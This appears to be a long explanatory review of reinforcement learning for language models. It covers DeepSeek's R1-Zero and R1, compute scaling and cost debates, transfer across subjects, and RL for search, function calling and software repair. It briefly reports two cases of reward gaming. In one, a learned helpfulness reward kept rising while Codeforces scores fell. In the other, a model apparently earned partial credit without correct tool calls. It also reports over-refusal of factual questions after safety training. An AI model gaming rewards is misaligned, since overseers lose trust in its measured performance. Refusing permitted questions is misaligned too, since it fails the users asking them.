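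Most of the improvement was on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy on the three easier levels quickly reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. During training, it rose from about 78 to 95 percent on level 4 and from about 55 to 90 percent on level 5, the hardest.

### Longer answers and rechecking

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor longer answers. The model also began to return to earlier steps and try other approaches. In the paper's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was solving the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning.

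One example doesn't show how common this was, so the researchers counted words. Three people listed ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the words, such as "but" and "however", occur in any kind of prose, and if the count is per answer, longer answers alone would explain much of the rise. The pattern for "wait" is stronger evidence. The word hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek raised the length limit.

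The model may have learned some of this rechecking before RL, from text by people who checked their work or from the output of other AI models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. The data also included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose.

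To test the second possibility, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small math model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned from the output of o1 or its imitators. After RL it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. RL can evidently produce a large relative gain without learning from earlier reasoning models, although including the base model's scores would make the comparison cleaner. The test does not show how much of the model's ability came from human writing.

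The size of the starting model also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer. DeepSeek saw clear gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a small model can also benefit if its pretraining included enough mathematics.

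### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed languages within an answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in four stages.

1. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought, which they called cold-start data. R1-Zero wrote the originals, and a filter kept those that were readable and had correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote more examples in that style, and people checked the results.
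2. RL followed, with the same kind of rewards as for R1-Zero and an additional reward for staying in one language. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.
3. The model from the second stage generated answers to many questions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 with correct results. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
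4. A final round of RL combined automatic checks for reasoning tasks with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper reports results at each stage on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| Model | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| R1 after stage 1 (SFT) | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| R1 after stage 2 (RL) | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| R1 after stage 3 (SFT) | 81.4% | 33.2% |
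| R1 after stage 4 (RL) | 83.5% | 34.4% |

The second stage gives the cleanest estimate of RL's contribution, about 8 points on medium problems and 7 on hard ones. Measured against R1-Zero, the fine-tuning in stage 1 added about as much on hard problems as RL did in stage 2, and more on medium ones. But the fine-tuning examples came from R1-Zero, so those gains also depend on earlier RL. Stage 3 started again from the base model, and imitating the stage 2 model's answers was enough to match that model on medium problems and slightly exceed it on hard ones.

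In mathematics, the four stages added little to what RL alone had achieved. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, two points more than R1-Zero. The difference was large in programming, where R1's rating on the contest site Codeforces was 2,029, better than 96 percent of human participants, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

The conversational tone that many users noticed in R1 is poor evidence of what RL produces. DeepSeek chose the tone for product reasons and warns in its paper that it mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I".

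The learned reward models in stage 4 caused reward hacking, which DeepSeek had avoided with R1-Zero. When the researchers trained against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

If imitating a model that has been through RL works so well, a smaller model may not need RL of its own. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million answers. Another copy received only SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage.

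| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation produced higher scores on every test, with a 26-point lead on AIME. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the more efficient way to improve small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require RL on a large model.

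The distilled model benefited indirectly from RL, because its examples came from a model about twenty times larger that had learned to write them largely through RL. The comparison is therefore not evidence against RL, but it does show that a small model's high reasoning score is little indication of how much RL that model received. The paper reports that RL on top of distillation brought significant further gains but gives no figures, and the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues are a reason for caution about such gains.

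### How scores grow with training compute

R1-Zero shows what one long run achieved. It does not show whether twice the training would have achieved much more. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, set 1,000 problems aside, and measured the share of correct answers on those every 100 steps. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

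$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the score after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 30 percent and has a ceiling of 61 percent, with $B = 2$. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ it has made half the possible gain and scores 45.5 percent. Doubling the compute brings it to 80 percent of the gain, a score of 54.8 percent, and doubling it again brings it to 94 percent, a score of 59.2 percent. The second doubling uses twice as much additional compute as the first but adds fewer than 5 points, compared with over 9 for the first.

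The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extending it to 100,000. The later scores followed the extended curve closely. Few results in this field are as strong, because the prediction could have been clearly wrong. The result also suggests that RL has diminishing and fairly predictable returns, at least while the model, the data and the method stay fixed.

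The performance ceiling depended on the training method, answer length and model size. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the final method differed by only about 0.02. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using one-sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so researchers can easily choose the wrong method from a small experiment.

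These curves show performance on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024, an outside test, also rose steadily in the largest run. But when each update used only a small batch of problems, scores on outside tests stalled early while scores on the held-out problems kept improving.

Newer work extends the test to other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, applied GRPO to Alibaba's base model Qwen3-14B-Base. They used 48,000 mathematics problems in one run and added 5,000 coding problems in another. Because nothing else happened to the model between measurements, any systematic change in its scores comes from the RL. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule,

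$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

under which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute, and $b$ sets the size of the gain. The rule cannot hold forever, since no score can exceed 100 percent, but it can be a good approximation to the middle of an S-curve.

The researchers fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. With mathematics alone, the scores stayed closer to the straight line, but with code added they began to level off and the S-curve predicted them better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for coding and planning.

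Frontier developers have published less. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's April 2026 report on its Muse Spark model, in which scores also rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Those scores were on training tasks, so they are weaker evidence about general reasoning than results on new problems.

### What the gains cost

Progress that looks steady on a logarithmic axis requires ten times as much compute for each further step. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's two o1 graphs to estimate how much compute the gains require. Over about a hundredfold increase in compute on each graph, letting o1 think longer when answering raised its AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while more RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

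The RL curve is therefore about half as steep. It rises about 16 points with each tenfold increase, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes almost four tenfold increases. Ord rounds this to a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute for the same gain as a 100-fold increase in thinking. A later OpenAI graph for o1 and its successor o3 fits the estimate well, rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

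Ord attributes this to how little information RL provides per unit of compute. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single reward at the end.

Still, scaling up RL was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total cost of training by only about 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025 the company xAI showed a chart suggesting that RL for its model Grok 4 had cost as much as pretraining.

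Ord also estimated how much RL compute would have to grow to match the gain from one generation of GPT models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a hundredfold per generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4, or about a millionfold in total. Other researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in the compute used for thinking. By Ord's rule, RL compute would then have to grow a millionfold. He concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might be affordable and that cheap gains from RL would end after that.

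The research group Epoch AI had made a milder forecast in *How far can reasoning models scale*. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training budgets in perhaps a year. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow with it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts that more thinking is often the more efficient way to solve tasks within a model's reach. But it argues that the cost of long answers may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. It also objects that the data on RL are thin and that RL methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

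Khatri and colleagues' results give the second objection some support. They found that a change in numerical precision can raise a method's ceiling by nine points, and that a larger model can get the same result with a sixth of the compute. Two OpenAI graphs from 2024 and 2025 are therefore a weak basis for a general exchange rate. Returns do diminish for a fixed method, but developers change their methods. Reasoning models kept improving quickly in 2026, although their developers have published too little to show how much of that was due to RL.

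Ord also argues that in the first reasoning models, RL notably improved performance even when the chain of thought stayed the same length, but that most of the gain came from chains about 30 times longer. On this view, RL mainly taught models to make use of more time.

That would still be a substantial improvement, since other models can't do much with the extra time. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, and GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than R1 but hardly raised GPT-4o's score. A long chain of thought can correct an early mistake, whereas separate attempts can't build on one another. The experiment shows that extra computation alone doesn't close the gap, but it doesn't measure how much of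 the gap is due to RL, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Transfer to other subjects

RLVR needs questions with checkable answers, so its wider value depends on whether training in mathematics and code helps in other subjects. OpenAI's figures for o1 suggest that it helps most in subjects that resemble mathematics. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 92.8 percent in physics, compared with 59.5 percent for GPT-4o. The gap was smaller in chemistry (64.7 against 40.2 percent) and smallest in biology (69.2 against 61.6 percent). OpenAI did not disclose how much science the training included, so part of the pattern may come from direct training in those subjects.

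Cheng and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved in mathematics, but on tests of other subjects, one often improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance in every subject.

The researchers also trained both models by SFT on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen, which had more in common with that larger model, got worse on many tests but did better on GPQA Diamond than either Qwen model trained with RL. SFT seems more likely than RL to damage other skills, though RL can damage them too.

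Their explanation treats solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then executing it. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, including on other questions that the model treats as similar. In the mathematical limit of their theory, the model uses only the strategies that training favored most, and their relative proportions stay the same. Suppose a base model approaches a planning problem by exhaustive search half the time, algebra 30 percent of the time and working backwards 20 percent of the time, and training in mathematics favors the first two equally. In the limit, the chance of choosing algebra rises from 30 percent to 0.30/0.80 = 37.5 percent, which helps if only algebra solves the problem. The chance of working backwards falls from 20 percent to zero, so the model fails if only that strategy works.

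Real training stops well short of that limit, and real strategies are harder to separate. But the theory explains how the same training can help with one subject and harm another, and why the result depends on the base model's tendencies.

The evidence for transfer is weaker for work that has no checkable answer, such as writing. OpenAI had people compare answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and GPT-4o on difficult open-ended requests. The raters preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it in some language tasks.

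R1 scored 87.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3 percent on ArenaHard, where a version of GPT-4 judges answers to general requests. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0 and 85.5 percent. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the benefits of large-scale RL generalize, but R1 had also trained directly for such requests. Its third stage included the 200,000 general examples, and its fourth used reward models based on preferences, with 66,000 questions about helpfulness. The scores therefore don't establish that practice in mathematics improved R1's writing.

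R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on some other tests. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format, R1 scored 83.3 percent and V3 scored 86.1 percent. On a set of factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7 percent and V3 scored 68.0 percent. DeepSeek attributed this gap mainly to safety training, which had made R1 refuse some of the questions.

DeepSeek reports that a language model can compare a short answer with a reference fairly reliably, but that this kind of automatic check works poorly for long pieces of writing, where people may disagree about what counts as good. For creative writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek continued to rely on SFT.

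## Reinforcement learning and better tool use

A model that uses tools gets a response after every call and has to decide what to do next, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem in text alone gets no outside response until it answers. Developers can still use RLVR to reward a correct final result, but the model must also learn when to call a tool, which tool to call, what arguments to give it and how to recover from an error.

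### How a model learns from a tool-using attempt

Suppose a training question is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 7 but not by both?" *ReTool*, by Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a method in which a rollout on this question would go as follows.

1. The model writes some reasoning, for example that a short program could count the numbers.
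2. It writes the program between two markers that identify it as code.
3. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model, runs the program in an isolated environment and adds the output, 381, to the text.
4. The model continues from there. It can write another program or give its final answer.
5. A verifier compares the answer with the reference. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1.

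If the program fails, the software gives the model the error message instead of a result, and the model can try to fix the code. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a failed program doesn't lower it if the model still gets the right answer.

The finished text contains tokens from both the model and the tool, but the update should change the probability only of those the model wrote. The interpreter produced "381", so making that token more probable would train the model to guess results instead of computing them. The problem is larger with a search engine, because a short query can return several long passages. If the model writes 200 tokens and receives 1,000 tokens of search results, five-sixths of an ordinary update would train the model to reproduce or avoid other people's text.

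Researchers therefore leave the returned text out of the calculation, which they call masking. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who trained models to use a search engine in *Search-R1*, average the training objective over the model's own tokens only:

$$\frac{\sum_t I_t \, \ell_t}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is what token $t$ contributes to the objective, and $I_t$ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine returned it. The model still reads the returned text and bases its next step on it. The same model averaged 43.1 percent on seven sets of questions after training with this masking and 34.3 percent after training without it.

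Working out which tool calls contributed to the result is harder. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a model to repair software, which can take dozens of steps. The model made ten attempts at each task, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if its final code passed the tests. If two of the ten attempts succeed, the GRPO formula gives each success an advantage of +2 and each failure an advantage of −0.5.

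Every token the model wrote in a successful attempt gets the same +2, even if some of its calls opened the wrong file. A failed attempt may contain thirty sensible calls and one bad edit at the end, and training makes all of them less probable. Averaging over many attempts helps, but the more calls an attempt contains, the harder it is to judge any one of them by the result.

PPO can in principle assign credit more finely, because its additional model estimates the advantage of each action. When Jin and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO, GRPO learned faster at first, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. Neither algorithm consistently had the higher final score. PPO did better when training started from a 7-billion-parameter base model (43.1 against 35.0 percent) and slightly worse when it started from the version tuned to follow instructions (38.5 against 39.6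 percent).

### A code interpreter for mathematics

Feng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems. They collected written solutions, used human experts and DeepSeek-R1 to remove bad ones, and automatically replaced hand calculations with code and its output. They trained the model on these solutions with SFT, then ran RL with PPO for 400 steps.

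They compared the result with three other versions of the model. One had the same SFT but no RL, and another went through SFT and 1,080 steps of RL using text only. The third was the original model. To reduce noise, they ran each contest 32 times and averaged the scores:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| SFT with the interpreter | 40.9% | 34.5% |
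| SFT and RL, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| SFT and RL with the interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The paper's headline comparison is with text-only RL, but part of that gap reflects how useful Python is for arithmetic, because the text-only model had no interpreter during the test. The comparison with the SFT model better isolates what the model learned about tools, because both models could run code. RL added 26 points on the 2024 contest and 15 on the 2025 contest, or about eight and four problems out of 30. The experiment did not include a model that received more SFT instead of RL, so it can't show whether further imitation would have closed some of the gap.

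The model also used the interpreter differently after RL. Its programs became almost five times as long and appeared earlier in the answer. The average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because code replaced long calculations. By the end, about 98 percent of answers contained code. Feng and colleagues interpret these changes as learning when to call the tool, but the model mainly learned to call it almost always. That works well on AIME, where a needless program does little harm, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognize when it doesn't need the tool.

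The model also sometimes corrected its own errors. In one example, its program failed because it called a function that was not defined in the same block of code. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a version that ran. The SFT data contained no examples meant to teach this, although its long solutions may well have included similar corrections in ordinary reasoning. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers counted words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. These corrections peaked early in training and then declined, which fits their explanation that the model was making fewer mistakes.

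The researchers also applied their method to web search, using Microsoft's Bing. Their system scored 46.6 percent on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and 26.5 percent on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding obscure facts on the Chinese web. The best competing systems built on the same model scored 40.7 and 14.1 percent. The results show that the method works with another tool, but not how much RL contributed, because the systems differ in more than their use of RL.

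Singh, Magazine and colleagues also rewarded only final outcomes in *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. They report gains over the base models in mathematics and function calling, the largest of which was 22 percentage points.

### Searching for facts

Search-R1 gives clearer evidence about learning when to call a tool. The prompt allowed the model to search any number of times and recommended no particular strategy. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

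Jin and colleagues trained on questions from two datasets and tested on seven. Three mostly contain questions about a single fact, and four contain questions that require combining several facts. One comparison method was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches once for the question and gives the model the results. These are the average scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

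| Method | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 22.7% | 14.6% |
| SFT | 26.4% | 16.4% |
| RL without search | 34.6% | 22.4% |
| RAG | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| RL with search | 52.5% | 36.1% |

Reinforcement learning with search beat retrieval-augmented generation by 8 points on single-fact questions and by 16 points on multi-step questions. One search often isn't enough to answer a multi-step question, because the next query depends on the first result. The model also searched more often as training went on.

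Two methods that prompted the untrained model to search while it reasoned averaged 20.6 and 23.9 percent across all seven datasets, compared with 30.4 percent for RAG. After RL, the model that controlled its own searches averaged 43.1 percent. This is good evidence that RL taught the model to choose and use searches better.

Some of the gain probably comes from the form of the answers, though. An exact match requires the right words and nothing else, so a model can score higher just by leaving out extra words. RL without search raised the average from 18.1 to 27.6 percent even though it gave the model no new source of information.

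The low SFT score is weak evidence about whether imitation can teach a model to search, because the SFT model was evidently answering from memory. On PopQA, one of the single-fact datasets, it scored 12.1 percent, about the same as the original model without search (14.0 percent) and far below RAG (39.2 percent). A fair test would have used a model trained on recorded searches.

### Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

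An assistant may have to choose among dozens of tools, each with its own inputs. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) of the chip company Nvidia studied this choice in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. In one of their examples, a user asks for the top market trends in the United States, and the available tools include a sales tax calculator, a source of futures prices and a tool called "market_trends". The assistant should call "market_trends" with the country set to "us".

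The reward is 1 if the model reasons in the required format, chooses the right tool and gets every argument right. Any mistake, such as "uk" instead of "us", makes the reward 0. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, whereas in SFT a correct call with its arguments in a different order would count as a series of wrong tokens.

The researchers then made one of the most direct comparisons of SFT and RL for tool use. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from an existing tool-use dataset and kept 5,518 answers with correct calls. They used these to train Qwen2.5 models in several ways and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls:

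| Training | Half the examples | All the examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the calls only | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| SFT on the reasoning and calls | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| RL | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| SFT with half, then RL with half | – | 83.2% |

With all the examples, RL scored about half a point higher than SFT that used both the reasoning and the calls, and only 0.07 points higher than SFT followed by RL. Without repeated training runs, these differences are too small to show which method is best. It is more informative that RL with half the examples scored slightly higher than SFT with all of them. RL also needed only the correct calls, while the better version of SFT needed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as well. However, RL generates several answers to each question, so using the same number of examples does not mean using the same amount of computation.

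This experiment tested how well models choose a tool and fill in its arguments, but only for one decision at a time. The near-tie may not hold in multi-turn cases, where a model has to react to what a tool returns.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) studied similar decisions in *ToolRL* but gave partial credit. Their reward has one point for the correct format and a score from −3 to 3 for the call itself. Suppose the right call is a weather tool with the city "Paris" and the date "Monday", and the model writes "Tuesday" instead. It gets one point for the tool's name, one for the names of the two arguments and one for the correct city, out of a maximum of four. The score for the call is

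$$6 \cdot \frac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5,$$

and the format point brings the reward to 2.5 out of a possible 4. If the model calls an entirely wrong tool in the correct format, it gets −3 + 1 = −2. With an all-or-nothing reward, both calls would simply be wrong, and the model would not learn that the first was much closer.

The researchers trained four models on 4,000 examples and tested them on a newer version of BFCL that includes multi-turn conversations:

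| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT on 400 examples, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.4% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.0% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.0% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 22.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 44.1% |

RL raised all four scores substantially. It beat SFT on the three Qwen models and tied with it on the Llama model. SFT made the largest Qwen model worse than it was before training, probably because the examples or settings were a poor fit. RL's 16-point gain over the original model is therefore a better measure of what it achieved than its 22-point lead over SFT, which is not a fair comparison of RL with imitation.

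The models improved mostly on single decisions. On multi-turn conversations, the largest Qwen model rose from 4 to 18 percent, but none of the other three models reached 4 percent after RL. Training on separate steps apparently did little to teach the smaller models to complete a whole sequence.

The two studies disagree about partial credit. Qian and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 46.2 to 36.7 percent and the Llama model's from 44.1 to 36.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia found that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.8 percent with an all-or-nothing reward and 82.6 percent with partial credit for the format and the tool's name. They suspect that the model learned to earn partial credit without getting the whole call right.

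Differences in the rewards may explain the disagreement. Nvidia gave no partial credit beyond the tool's name, so an answer with one wrong argument earned no more than an answer with five wrong arguments. The reward in *ToolRL* kept rising as more arguments became correct. Partial credit should also help weak models most, because they rarely get a whole call right and would otherwise have few successes to learn from. In *ToolRL*, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored less than 2 points lower with the all-or-nothing reward than with partial credit.

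Longer reasoning did not help with these tasks. Adding a reward for length cut the smallest Qwen model's score from 46.2 to 33.2 percent, and the Nvidia models' answers, unlike R1-Zero's, did not get longer during RL. Choosing a function from a list probably doesn't require thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Repairing software

Software repair combines all these decisions in one long task. The standard benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source programs. A model solves a problem if the repaired program passes a set of tests.

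Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, applied RL to fixing software problems in *SWE-RL*. They collected public records of how developers had fixed problems and gave the model each problem with the relevant files. Answers in the wrong format received a reward of −1, and all others received a reward from 0 to 1 based on how closely their changes matched the developer's text. The researchers also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model hardly ever received that reward because programmers can fix the same problem in many ways. The similarity score still gives a low reward to a correct repair that looks different from the developer's.

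The model did not run any code or call any tools during this training, so *SWE-RL* is evidence about repairing code more than about using tools. To measure the skill itself, the researchers gave each model the right files and let it write one repair:

| Model | Correct format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

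Most of the rise from 5.4 to 34.8 percent reflects better formatting. The original model rarely produced an edit that the software could apply, but when it did, it solved the problem 44 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the RL model. The original model probably got the format right mostly on easy problems, so the lower rate doesn't mean that RL made the model worse. The RL model's 5-point lead over the SFT model is a better estimate of what RL added, because both had mastered the format.

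The paper's headline score of 41.0 percent required much more computation. The model wrote 500 possible repairs for each problem, and the system used tests to choose among them. With 20 repairs per problem, it scored 33.6 percent.

Format also explains most of an apparent gain in mathematics. After RL on software problems alone, the model's score on MATH rose from 63.2 to 73.7 percent. When the researchers also accepted answers in another common format, the original model scored 70.9 percent, so the gain shrank to less than 3 points. The model gained more on a test of reasoning about what short programs do, rising from 60.5 to 71.6 percent on one part, but the SFT model scored 68.4 percent on that part.

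Golubev and colleagues trained a model with tools to run commands, search files and edit code, and it saw the result of each action before choosing the next. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 7,249 tasks, after removing tasks whose tests gave different results on repeated runs. The model attempted each task ten times. The researchers then used SFT to train it on the 6,548 successful attempts, leaving out steps with badly formatted commands. This gave the model practice with the tools without examples from a stronger model.

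RL followed in two stages. The second doubled both the amount of text the model could work with and the number of steps it could take. Besides the 500 standard problems, the researchers used newer ones from May and June 2025 that were not in the training data:

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | May problems | June problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After SFT on its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
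| After the first stage of RL | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage of RL | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The first stage of RL gives the clearest comparison, because the models before and after it had the same text limit. It added 15 points on the standard problems and 10 to 14 points on the newer ones. This is among the best evidence that RL improves performance on long tasks that use tools. The benefit of the second stage is less certain, because the model also had a larger text limit during the test and its scores on the newer problems hardly changed.

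The reward also discouraged unnecessarily long attempts by shrinking with each step beyond a set number. For example, if the penalty began at 40 steps and the limit was 80, a successful attempt of 60 steps would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

Later agents have started from much stronger models, and the gains from RL vary. In *SWE-Master* (2026), SFT brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 57.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and RL raised that to 61.4 percent. With eight attempts per problem, RL's advantage shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6, with the SFT model at 70.2 percent and the RL model at 70.8 percent. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that RL raised a Qwen3 model from about 32 to 42 percent on a version of the test that covers several programming languages. The 42 percent is the highest point on the training curve, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would at a point chosen in advance.

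Developers have also changed the feedback. The survey of agentic RL by Zhang and colleagues describes DeepSWE, whose only reward came from completing the task, and Qwen3-Coder, which practiced in 20,000 environments at once. *SWE-RM* (2025) replaced test results with a learned reward model and reports a score 3 points higher than with tests. This is a little surprising given DeepSeek's trouble with learned reward models, but a graded score can distinguish between two repairs that both fail a pass-or-fail test. *FC-SWE* (2026) focuses on training agents to recover after a check of their repair.

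Frontier companies have published less about what RL contributes. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it said it had used RL to teach the model how and when to use tools, but it did not publish scores from before and after that training.

### Collapse, needless calls and unfamiliar tools

RL can also destroy a model's ability to use tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (June 2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. A model earned a positive reward only if it completed the whole conversation, including every tool call.

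During RL, the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model suddenly fell to almost zero. The researchers traced the collapse to control tokens, which mark where a tool call begins or where the model's turn ends. RL made some of these tokens far too probable. At first, stray control tokens appeared in ordinary sentences. Later, the model did little except open a tool call and immediately end its turn.

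The model could still use tools. Hao and colleagues tested it on ACEBench, another set of tool-use tasks, in two formats. In the format used in training, it scored 0 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for the original model. In a different format, it scored 24.8 percent, close to the original model's 26.0 percent. The damage evidently affected the model's ability to write calls in one format more than its ability to choose them.

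The researchers then tried several ways of adding correct examples to the training. The table gives average scores across four kinds of multi-turn task:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| RL | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT, then RL | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| RL alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.8% | 19.5% |

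Alternating RL and SFT worked best. Whenever all the model's attempts at a task failed, the researchers added the correct solution to the next round of SFT. This helps because GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures, and it also gives the model regular practice in writing tool calls correctly. In the last version, the model also learned from comments a language model wrote on what had gone well or badly in each attempt. The comments helped one model but not the other.

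SFT before RL did not always prevent collapse. It kept the older model stable, but the newer one still collapsed after doing better than it had with RL alone. Stopping training earlier would have kept some of that gain. Two other remedies left both models near zero: mixing correct solutions into the groups of attempts used for RL, and giving the models hints while they practiced. Both models were very small and the training set had only 300 tasks, so larger models may be less fragile. Golubev and colleagues succeeded with a 72-billion-parameter model, which shows that collapse is not inevitable in long tasks.

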